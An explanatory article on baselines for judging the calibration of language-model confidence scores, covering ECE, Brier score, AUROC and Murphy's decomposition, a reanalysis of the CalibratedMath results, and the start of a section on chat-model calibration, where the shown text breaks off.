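# Baselines for evaluating the calibration of language-model confidence

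## What calibration measures and why a score needs a reference point

A language model can give each of its answers a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Perfect calibration means that P(correct | c = p) = p for every value p that the score c takes. Meteorologists developed many of the tools for checking this, because a rain forecast is also a probability that can be compared with a yes-or-no outcome.

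Calibration matters to anyone who must decide which answers to act on and which to check first, but developers rarely report it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found many benchmark results but no calibration figures.

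A calibration error is hard to interpret on its own. Whether an error of 0.08 is good depends on what a trivial method would have scored on the same answers. Researchers mostly use two such methods as reference points. One is a constant predictor, which gives every answer the same confidence, such as the model's overall accuracy. The other uses the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer while writing it, which is available without asking the model another question.

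### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes its text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one token becomes the output. A token score is a confidence score computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. (Some papers call it the answer logit, or logit-based confidence.) For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, there are three usual ways to get a single number:

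- the product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- the arithmetic mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- the geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, these come to 0.36, 0.73 and 0.71.

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the answer's exact wording, and it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Two hundred tokens at 0.99 each multiply to 0.13. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a study of confidence in AI agents, harder tasks led to longer actions, so the products all fell close to zero and the scores were nearly useless. Many studies prefer the geometric mean because it corrects for length. Both means lie between 0 and 1, but neither is the probability of any event, and they may or may not track correctness.

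Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) stress in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that how likely a text is differs from how likely it is to be true. If a model makes a mistake midway through a calculation, the wrong total may be almost the only sensible continuation, so its tokens get probabilities near 1. Ma and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of mathematical word problems. For every pairing of model and problem set, averaging over the whole text, including the reasoning, gave better calibrated scores than averaging over the tokens of the final answer, although the margin of error was too wide in some pairings to be sure of the difference.

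A token score also depends on the text before the answer, which Kim and Kang (2026) call the scoring context in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. The same answer can get a quite different token score after a long instruction than after a bare question.

P(True) takes a different route, which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022. The researcher shows the model the question together with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probabilities of the two possible replies:

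P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

This is still a token probability, but it is the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's own words. For this reason it is also called the indirect logit.

Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either a number ("Probability: 0.85") or a word such as "likely". Kim and Kang prompt the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, in one reply. Of the three kinds of score, this is the only one that a person chatting with a model sees, and often the only one available to outside researchers, since some companies do not release token probabilities.

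### The metrics

All the metrics below use each answer's confidence c and a label y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, follows the definition of calibration most directly. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

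ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Lower is better. The result depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall.

The Brier score goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the work of a forecaster at the US Weather Bureau. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, the average of (c − y)². A correct answer at confidence 0.9 costs 0.01, and a wrong one at 0.9 costs 0.81. Lower is again better. The squaring is there for a reason. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and the model reports c, the expected cost is

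q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (q − c)²

and the last term vanishes only at c = q. A forecaster therefore cannot improve the expected score by reporting anything other than an honest probability. Statisticians call scores with this property proper. ECE lacks it.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Dividing every confidence by ten doesn't change AUROC, so a confidence score can have an excellent AUROC and very poor calibration.

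The Brier skill score builds the comparison into the metric:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of a reference predictor)

Perfect confidence gets 1, anything equal to the reference gets 0, and anything worse is negative, with no lower limit.

### What a constant predictor scores

Call the share of correct answers in a test set the base rate, a. A constant predictor gives every answer the confidence c. A fraction a of the answers then costs (1 − c)² each and the rest cost c² each. The algebra is the same as in the proof of propriety above, with the base rate in place of q:

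Brier score of a constant = a(1 − a) + (a − c)²

Its ECE is |a − c|, because all the answers land in one bin. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

If c equals a, the ECE drops to zero and the Brier score drops to a(1 − a), the lowest that any constant can reach on that test set. This Brier score is the base-rate floor. A predictor can therefore achieve a perfect ECE without using any information about individual answers. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses the term "bucket collapse" for when this happens in practice. The confidences all fall at the base rate, so the measured ECE is zero, but the confidence scores are of little use.

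The floor also changes with the base rate. It is 0.25 when half the answers are right, 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0475 at 95%. A Brier score of 0.09 is therefore good when the model gets half the answers right, but at 90% it is no better than always reporting the base rate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* gives the example of a rain forest, where a forecaster who predicts a 95% chance of rain every day gets a very low Brier score. The same arithmetic applies when accuracy is low. On four-option questions, someone who guesses at random and reports a confidence of 0.25 each time scores about 0.19, which is the chance floor for such a test.

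The base-rate floor is a slightly unfair baseline because nobody knows a until the test has been marked. A transferred constant c, chosen on other data, is more realistic, and its score exceeds the floor by (a − c)². For example, a constant of 0.8 learned on a training set where 80% of answers were right scores 0.22 on a test set where only 70% are, against a floor of 0.21. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, note that the skill score stays proper if the base rate comes from separate data, but is proper only in the limit of very large samples if the evaluator takes the base rate from the test itself.

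The choice of reference matters because some unskilled forecasts score better than others. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that, for a large class of metrics, no proper score can treat all unskilled forecasts alike, so a forecast may look skilful against random numbers but do no better than a constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled one, which for the Brier score is always a constant.

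### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, and the split shows precisely when a confidence score beats the base rate. Group the answers by confidence value. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the answers, all with confidence cₖ, and let aₖ be the accuracy in that group. Inside a group the confidence is constant, so the constant-predictor formula applies and the group's Brier score is aₖ(1 − aₖ) + (aₖ − cₖ)². Averaging over the groups gives

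Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)

The group accuracies average out to a, so the second sum equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of the group accuracies. (*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the same algebra line by line.) That leaves:

Brier = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

or, in Murphy's terms, reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite the name, a smaller value is better. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, and a larger value is better. A score has high resolution if its values sort the answers into groups that are mostly right and groups that are mostly wrong. Uncertainty is the base-rate floor again. It does not depend on the predictor and never exceeds 0.25.

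Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets the terms in a way that is easier to remember. Reliability is how much the Brier score improves when each original confidence is replaced with the actual accuracy of its group. Resolution is how much better these new confidences score than the constant forecast.

Putting the decomposition into the skill score, with the base rate as reference, gives

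skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

Skill is positive exactly when resolution is larger than reliability. Resolution measures how well the score separates answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely, and reliability is the penalty for confidence values that don't match observed accuracy. Both terms are zero for a constant confidence equal to the base rate, so its skill is zero.

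A forecast can sort events well and still score worse than a constant. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example in which an event has one of six probabilities, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.55, each equally often. The forecaster reports all of them exactly except the highest, for which it reports 1 instead of 0.55. Overconfidence in that one group produces a reliability term of 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so the forecast has a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.3. The forecasts are still in perfect order, and the AUROC works out at about 0.73.

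Small samples add a complication. In a group of 40 answers with a true accuracy of 40%, luck alone typically moves the observed accuracy by about eight percentage points. A genuinely well-calibrated score spread over ten bins will therefore show some ECE on any finite test, while a constant at the test's own base rate shows exactly none. Siegert simulated runs of 250 forecasts and found reliability and resolution each too high by about 0.003 on average. In the difference between the two, which is what skill depends on, these errors nearly cancel. (If confidences vary within a bin, the three terms also fail to add up exactly to the Brier score, but with narrow bins the remainder is small.)

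### A worked example with 100 answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. Predictor A assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Predictor B assigns 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.6 to the other 40, of which 16 are right.

B is overconfident in both groups, by 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 in the first and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 in the second, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. For the Brier score, the 54 right and 6 wrong answers in the first group contribute 54 × 0.0025 + 6 × 0.9025 = 5.55, and the 16 right and 24 wrong answers in the second contribute 16 × 0.16 + 24 × 0.36 = 11.2. Dividing the total of 16.75 by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.1675.

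AUROC is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. With 70 right and 30 wrong answers, there are 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, and 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 are ties. AUROC is therefore (1,296 + 708/2) / 2,100 = 1,650 / 2,100, or about 0.79.

| | A: always 0.7 | B: 0.95 or 0.6 | B with corrected values (0.9 or 0.4) |
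|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.1675 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

A has the better ECE, but it doesn't help someone who wants to act only on the safer answers. With A, they can accept all 100 answers, including 30 errors, or accept none. With B, they can accept 60 answers, including 6 errors.

In Murphy's terms, B has a reliability of 0.0175 and a resolution of 0.06. The difference of 0.0425, divided by the uncertainty of 0.21, gives B's skill of 0.20. The last column shows that once someone has marked enough of B's answers to correct its numbers, its ECE falls to zero and its skill rises to 0.29. A can't be improved this way because its numbers are already calibrated and contain no information that a correction could recover.

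B's overconfidence still harms some users. A user who accepts answers only when they are at least 92% likely to be right, and who trusts B's 0.95, will accept 60 answers, only 90% of which are right. That user would have done better with A, because they would have accepted nothing. Calibration error therefore matters, but how much depends on the decision, and in this example B is the better tool for most people.

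### Three confidence scores on SimpleQA

Real scores can be much further from the constant than B is. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. They sampled 16 responses to each question, left out refusals and responses that ran out of space, and compared three confidence scores.

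For verbalised confidence, the model received a follow-up message and had to state the probability that its guess was correct. For P(True), it received a new prompt with the question and the proposed answer and had to reply with one word, True or False. The paper calls this score "logit-based", a term that elsewhere usually means the token score. The third score, agreement among samples, was the share of responses to a question that gave the same answer as the one being evaluated. If 12 of 16 responses name the same city, that city gets a confidence of 0.75. Another language model judged which responses meant the same thing.

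They measured calibration with root-mean-square calibration error, a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging, then takes the square root. They used 20 bins.

| | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |
| Constant at the base rate | 0 | 0.5 |

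The last row follows from the definitions, and Matta and colleagues give the one-line proof for the calibration error. The constant has a much lower calibration error than the other three scores. The AUROC column shows that agreement among samples separates right answers from wrong ones well, while verbalised confidence and P(True) barely do. Matta and colleagues trace these weak results to saturation. Both scores were at the extremes, mostly near certainty, whether or not the answer was right.

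The paper does not do this calculation, but squaring its root-mean-square calibration errors gives Murphy's reliability term, apart from a small remainder due to binning. The results are about 0.61 for verbalised confidence, 0.49 for P(True) and 0.06 for agreement among samples. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, which cannot exceed 0.25, so verbalised confidence and P(True), taken at face value, must have had negative skill in this experiment, whatever the model's accuracy was. Their Brier scores were at least about twice the score from always predicting the base rate. Agreement needed a resolution above 0.06 to beat that constant prediction. Its AUROC of 0.825 makes this plausible, but the two published metrics are not enough to confirm it.

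These results come from one model on SimpleQA, a hard test on which overconfident models do badly. Verbalised confidence does better in other settings. Agreement also required 16 responses per question, while the other two scores need one response and a short follow-up.

In a smaller run in the same paper, on 200 of the questions, the small model LLaMA-3.2-3B got nothing right, yet its verbalised confidence had a calibration error of 0.000, the best in the table. The other figures reported for it imply that it was an accidental constant predictor, stating a confidence of zero every time. Its AUROC was undefined because there were no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

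### Two baselines for two questions

The constant and the token score test different things. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) was the first language-model study to compare a model's stated confidence with both. Research on generated code has since adopted the skill score. Many papers use only one of the two baselines, and it is easy to conclude more from the result than that baseline supports.

Comparison with a constant predictor tests whether a confidence score carries any information about individual answers. A score that beats the base-rate predictor on the Brier score must have given higher confidence to answers that were more often right. This is a modest achievement, since crude cues may be enough for it. Siegert warns that the plain base rate is often a poor reference in weather forecasting, because simple patterns in the data already beat it. In his example, a model predicts European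 summer temperatures three months ahead. Its forecast error is more than a third lower than that of the long-run distribution of temperatures, but less than a quarter lower than that of a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

For language models, the crude cue is the difficulty of the question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and a predictor that used each question's difficulty but not the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.00, 0.25 and 0.50 for the constant. The difficulty predictor has skill, achieving about a third of the possible improvement in Brier score over the constant, yet it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Most tests would miss this because they collect only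 one answer per question.

Comparing verbalised confidence with the token score tests whether asking the model for its confidence improves on the probabilities it produced while answering. It does not test whether either one beats a constant forecast at the base rate. Suppose verbalised confidence has a Brier score of 0.30 on some test, the token score has 0.40, and the constant has 0.21. Asking the model was better than reading its token probabilities, but both were worse than ignoring the model's confidence and always predicting the base rate. Verbalised confidence can also beat the constant and still lose to the token score, in which case the extra question did not improve the Brier score.

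*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports experiments that interfered with a model's internal activity. Interfering at the position that directly produces the first token of the answer did not change the confidence the model stated afterwards, but the same interference at a position just after the answer changed it substantially. This suggests that the model evaluates its answer in a separate step and does not just read back its token probabilities. Its stated confidence could therefore contain information that the token score lacks, but it could equally well be a worse judgement.

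Kim and Kang insist that verbalised confidence and the token score can be meaningfully compared only if both scores and the correctness label belong to the same answer. Even then, finding that one score outperforms the other does not quite settle whether asking the model for its confidence adds information. Verbalised confidence might be the weaker score by itself but still catch errors that the token score misses, so that a combination of the two beats either one. To find out, a researcher has to build and test the combination, because a table that reports each score separately cannot show how well they work together.

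## CalibratedMath: verbalised confidence against token probabilities and a constant

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) began the two-baseline comparison with arithmetic questions. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, they trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to write a confidence after each answer, then tested whether the confidences stayed calibrated on kinds of questions missing from the training examples. Arithmetic suited this test because GPT-3's mistakes differ from people's. GPT-3 was bad at multiplications like 2 × 3 × 7, so it could not become calibrated by copying human confidence.

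### The questions and the training labels

The test set, CalibratedMath, has 21 arithmetic tasks, and a program generates the questions and answers. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and in how the numbers look ("1000" or "1,000"). The tasks form three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? | training |
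| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? | test |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100 | test |

Add-subtract also includes rounding and number sequences. Multi-answer questions have several correct answers, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 65%, compared with 21% on Add-subtract. It did somewhat worse on Multiply-divide than on Add-subtract. A model that has learned its confidence levels from Add-subtract therefore needs to be much more confident on Multi-answer and slightly less confident on Multiply-divide.

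To make the training labels, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each Add-subtract sub-task, recorded GPT-3's answers, and calculated its accuracy. They used that accuracy as the target confidence for every example from the sub-task. If GPT-3 gets 19% of a sub-task's questions right, every example from that sub-task is labelled "19%", including the ones GPT-3 answered correctly.

Lin and colleagues call this label a "proxy objective" in their slides and concede in the paper that it can go wrong. A model might learn to put low confidence on 10 × 10 = 100 because GPT-3 usually fails at two-digit multiplication. Reinforcement learning with a proper score as the reward would have been more principled, but supervised training was easier through OpenAI's interface. Later methods use whether each answer was correct. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, trains a model with a version of the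 Brier score computed from the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens.

The proxy can penalise a perfect forecast. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, both have the label 50%, so training penalises a model that gives 100% to the right answer and 0% to the wrong one. As training went on, the error against the labels kept falling, but the Brier score against the actual outcomes levelled off or got worse. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples.

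### The four setups

GPT-3's original answers stay fixed throughout, so every setup is scored on the same answers.

- **Verbalised confidence.** The fine-tuned model writes a percentage after the answer. In another version it writes one of five words, each of which stands for the middle of a range: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.
- **Token score**, or answer logit. This is the length-normalised probability of the answer's tokens, straight from GPT-3 with no extra training.
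- **P(True)**, or indirect logit. The text "True/false:" follows the answer, and the score is the probability of "True". A separate copy of GPT-3 learned this from the Add-subtract examples, with the real outcome of each answer as its label.
- **Constant.** Every test answer gets the same confidence, the value with the best Brier score on the training set.

The best constant for the Brier score is always the base rate, so this last value is GPT-3's accuracy on Add-subtract, which is how Lin and colleagues describe it in the notes published with their code. It is a transferred constant and, unlike the base-rate floor, uses no information about GPT-3's accuracy on either test set.

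The three confidence scores differed in their training. The token score was not trained, so comparing it with verbalised confidence mixes the effect of asking the model for its confidence with the effect of training it on thousands of examples. P(True) had more precise training labels than verbalised confidence, but Lin and colleagues could not use their stopping rule for it.

### The published results

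The paper reports the Brier score, which it calls MSE, and the mean absolute deviation (MAD), a version of ECE whose bins all hold the same number of answers. Lower is better for both. The paper prints them as percentages, so 0.220 appears as 22.0.

| | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence (numbers) | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
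| Token score | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True) | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, GPT-3's verbalised confidence easily wins on both Brier score and MAD. On Multiply-divide, however, it only matches the constant on Brier score, where the token score is best, and it has the worst MAD of the four.

The token score comes out far too low on Multi-answer because it measures how likely GPT-3 was to choose one answer over other correct ones. For example, there are 46 prime numbers below 208. A model that could identify all of them and picked one at random would give each a probability of about 2%, even though any of them would be correct. The result is good evidence that verbalised confidence works for questions with many right answers. It is weaker evidence that verbalised confidence is better than token probabilities in general,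 and the results on Multiply-divide, where each question has one right answer, are evidence against that.

P(True) does not have this problem, because it is the probability that the proposed answer is true, but it was also much too low on Multi-answer. Lin and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the training set, where most answers were wrong. Verbalised confidence was also too low, but by less. The fine-tuned model seemed to write only percentages it had seen as training labels, few of which were high.

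### What the constant's scores reveal

The constant's confidence c is the training accuracy. Its MAD, |a − c| for a test accuracy of a, is therefore the change in accuracy between training and test, as a footnote in the paper points out. GPT-3 was 31.1 percentage points more accurate on Multi-answer than in training, and 8.5 points less accurate on Multiply-divide. (This treats all the answers as a single bin. If an evaluator split tied answers into several bins, luck could push some bins above c and others below, and the average gap would come out larger.)

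The paper does not print the accuracies themselves, but they can be recovered from the constant's two scores. The figures in the rest of this subsection are calculated from the published tables. A constant has a Brier score of a(1 − a) + (a − c)², and the last term is the square of its MAD, so:

- Multi-answer: a(1 − a) = 0.341 − 0.311² = 0.244, which gives a = 0.58 or 0.42
- Multiply-divide: a(1 − a) = 0.153 − 0.085² = 0.146, which gives a = 0.18 or 0.82

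The constant must lie 0.311 below the accuracy on Multi-answer and 0.085 above the accuracy on Multiply-divide. Only the accuracies 0.58 and 0.18 give the same constant both times, about 0.26. (These are means, so they need not match the medians of 65% and 21%.) The base-rate floors are 0.244 and 0.146, and with them one can work out the skill of each setup against both kinds of constant:

| Brier skill score | Multi-answer: against the transferred constant | Multi-answer: against the base-rate floor | Multiply-divide: against the transferred constant | Multiply-divide: against the base-rate floor |
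|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence (numbers) | +0.35 | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Token score | −0.10 | −0.53 | +0.32 | +0.29 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.38 | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| Transferred constant | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.05 |

On Multiply-divide, the choice of constant hardly matters because accuracy changed little, and the transferred constant is only 0.007 worse than a constant set to the base rate. On Multi-answer it is 0.097 worse, and any method that raises its confidence on the easier questions can beat it. Verbalised confidence beats the transferred constant there by 0.121, but it would beat the base-rate constant by only 0.024. P(True) is slightly better than the transferred constant and still far worse than the base-rate constant.

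The transferred constant is still a valid baseline, because a model that becomes more confident when the questions get easier has done something useful. But the floor better shows whether the scores would still help someone who had already marked a sample of answers and knew roughly how accurate the model was.

Confidence scores with negative skill can also carry information about which answers are right. In Murphy's decomposition, reliability is a mean of squared gaps, so it is at least the square of the MAD. For verbalised confidence on Multiply-divide, the squared MAD is 0.036 and the Brier score is 0.009 above the floor, so resolution must be at least about 0.027, if the remainder from binning is small. The percentages did sort the answers to some extent, but they were too inaccurate for this to show in the Brier score. On Multi-answer, the same calculation gives a resolution of at least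 0.055 for P(True) and at least 0.051 for verbalised confidence. P(True) may therefore have been as good as verbalised confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it had the worst MAD in the table.

Lin and colleagues also trained on Multiply-divide and tested on the other two groups, and an appendix to the paper gives results that can be used to check these accuracies. The constant's scores in that run imply accuracies of 0.26 on Add-subtract and 0.57 on Multi-answer, with a constant of about 0.18. All three values match the figures above to within rounding.

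The reversed run is also the clearest example of how relying on these two baselines can mislead. On Multi-answer, verbalised confidence scored 0.363, beating both the token score (0.374) and the transferred constant (0.401). But the base-rate floor was 0.245, so verbalised confidence had a skill of about −0.48 against the base rate. Accuracy had jumped by almost 40 points from training to test, and labels above 50% were rare in the training set.

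### Numbers, words and a discrepancy between two tables

A later table in the paper compares verbalised confidence with two other predictors. It lists scores for verbalised confidence of 0.290 and 0.240 on Multi-answer, and 0.127 and 0.106 on Multiply-divide, which are quite different from those in the main results. The table labels the row only "Verbalized probability (finetune)", but an appendix gives the same four figures for the version that expresses confidence in words. The main results use the version that expresses it in numbers.

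| | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: MAD | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised, numbers | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Verbalised, words | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Simple features of the question | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Linear probe | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |
| Transferred constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
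| Base-rate floor (calculated) | 0.244 | 0 | 0.146 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues write that verbalised numbers and verbalised words perform similarly, and the two formats' errors do correlate strongly across sub-tasks. However, numbers beat the base rate only on Multi-answer (a skill of +0.10, against −0.06 on Multiply-divide), while words beat it only on Multiply-divide (+0.13, against −0.19 on Multi-answer).

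For the confidence "words", the experiments used five arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom") because they did very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". The model had to learn from the training labels alone what each name stood for.

Part of the difference between the formats comes from forcing the model to give a single output. When Lin and colleagues instead averaged over the possible outputs, weighted by probability, words improved from 0.290 to 0.260 on Multi-answer and numbers from 0.220 to 0.215. On Multiply-divide, words stayed at 0.127 and numbers improved slightly, to 0.150.

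### Could the model just be counting digits?

GPT-3 does worse on long numbers, so it might have learned only to lower its confidence when a question contains them. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same Add-subtract labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The regression (the "simple features" row) scored worse than both forms of verbalised confidence on both test sets, though it was only 0.007 worse than confidence expressed in words on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, it also scored worse than the constant.

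This rules out one particular digit-counting rule, but the rule was at a disadvantage. The sub-tasks differ in operation, digits and format, so these features come close to determining the label on the training set. The test sets then consist of operations that were not in the regression's training data, and the weight it fitted for "+" is no help with "mod". GPT-3, by contrast, had been pretrained on text about multiplication and division. A fairer baseline would include some information about how hard each type of test question is.

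The same problem arises in weather forecasting. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where the weather is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast is each island's long-run average. If the islands have different climates and the evaluator pools their data, these forecasts appear to have skill. Suppose it is warm on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other. Forecasting 0.9 and 0.1 gives a Brier score of 0.09 against a pooled floor of 0.25, a skill of 0.64, although the forecasts don't distinguish warm days from other days on either island. To avoid this, Hamill and Juras work out the floor separately for each island and average the results.

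CalibratedMath's training labels are the model's average accuracies on each sub-task, like the long-run averages for the islands. A model that learned only those averages would beat the base rate of the whole set, as the difficulty predictor simulated by Xia and colleagues did. A stricter baseline would therefore predict each sub-task's accuracy, a, and its score would be the average of a(1 − a) over the sub-tasks. The paper shows sub-task accuracies only in a histogram, so this score can't be calculated exactly, but on Multi-answer it must be below the base rate's 0.244 because the accuracies vary. Verbalised confidence beat the base rate there by 0.024, and that lead could easily disappear against the stricter baseline.

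Lin and colleagues offer some evidence that GPT-3 used information it already contained. They trained a linear probe to predict whether GPT-3's answer was correct, using embeddings (lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text) of each question and answer together. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had adapted to judge similarity of meaning and had not trained on confidence. On Multiply-divide the probe scored 0.140, better than the constant and slightly better than the floor. On Multi-answer it beat the transferred constant but not the regression on simple features.

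The paper says that the probe does worse than verbalised confidence. This is true of the version that uses words, which is in the same table as the probe, but the version that uses numbers scored 0.155 on Multiply-divide and does worse than the probe.

GPT-3's confidences were almost as well calibrated with 50 labelled Add-subtract examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on far more. Fifty examples cannot cover 109 sub-tasks, so Lin and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-3 learned new signs of difficulty from them. The result, which they call tentative evidence, suggests that GPT-3 already had some information about difficulty. It doesn't show whether that information was about how hard the question was or whether the particular answer was right.

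### Models that are too weak or too strong for the test

Lin and colleagues also tried smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and found them so bad at arithmetic that "guessing 0% for every question would achieve reasonable calibration". This is because, with a constant confidence of 0, the Brier score and the MAD both equal the model's accuracy. If a model gets 5% of answers right and always reports 0% confidence, it scores 0.05 on both metrics, which is better than any of GPT-3's confidence scores achieved on either.

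CalibratedMath's questions can be too easy to test the calibration of current models. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the difficulty of a multiplication by its load, the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes at loads up to 100 and began to make them only at around 360, roughly the load of multiplying two ten-digit numbers. CalibratedMath's example 8 × 64 has a load of 9. On questions like that, a constant confidence of 100% would get a perfect Brier score for such a model, because there would be no errors to predict.

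Models make errors again when the numbers are longer, and a constant is then too weak a baseline. Balter and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the load alone whether a model will get a multiplication right. For typed numerals, it explained 64% of the variation in correctness for GPT-5.4, 58% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% for the larger of two Qwen models. The share of variance explained equals the Brier skill score against the base rate. These figures are high partly because the regression was fitted and scored on the same problems, and partly because the problems ranged from trivial to nearly impossible. Even so, a confidence score with a skill of 0.4 on such a test might contain less information than a count of the digits.

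Digit counts miss some patterns. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models and model set-ups, most of them from 2025, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell with length, but unevenly, for all except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, because its tokens hold up to three digits and numbers of other lengths leave a remainder that it tends to misalign. Other errors came from columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a model carries a one when it shouldn't or fails to carry one when it should. Bie and colleagues found that these errors are roughly independent, so a model gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an error in each column. Anyone can work out n from the question alone.

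## Chat models: when the token-probability baseline is itself badly calibrated

Before ChatGPT existed, Lin and colleagues took their token score from GPT-3, a model trained mostly to predict text. By 2023 most people were using chat models, which developers train further after this pretraining. This post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model more for answers that people would prefer. Post-training changes the model's token probabilities and therefore the usual baseline for verbalised confidence.

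OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed in two calibration plots that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its accuracy before post-training and clearly further from it afterwards. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in the open model Llama-2-70B in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They then asked whether a chat model could compensate by stating its confidence in words or numbers.

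### Several ways to ask

Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they did not train the models to express confidence. They only varied the prompt:

- In the one-stage format, the model gives its best guess and the probability that it is correct in a single reply.
- In the two-stage format, the model gives its guess first, and a second message asks for the probability.
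- In the several-guesses format, the model gives two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as its answer. Psychologists had found that people are less overconfident after considering alternatives.
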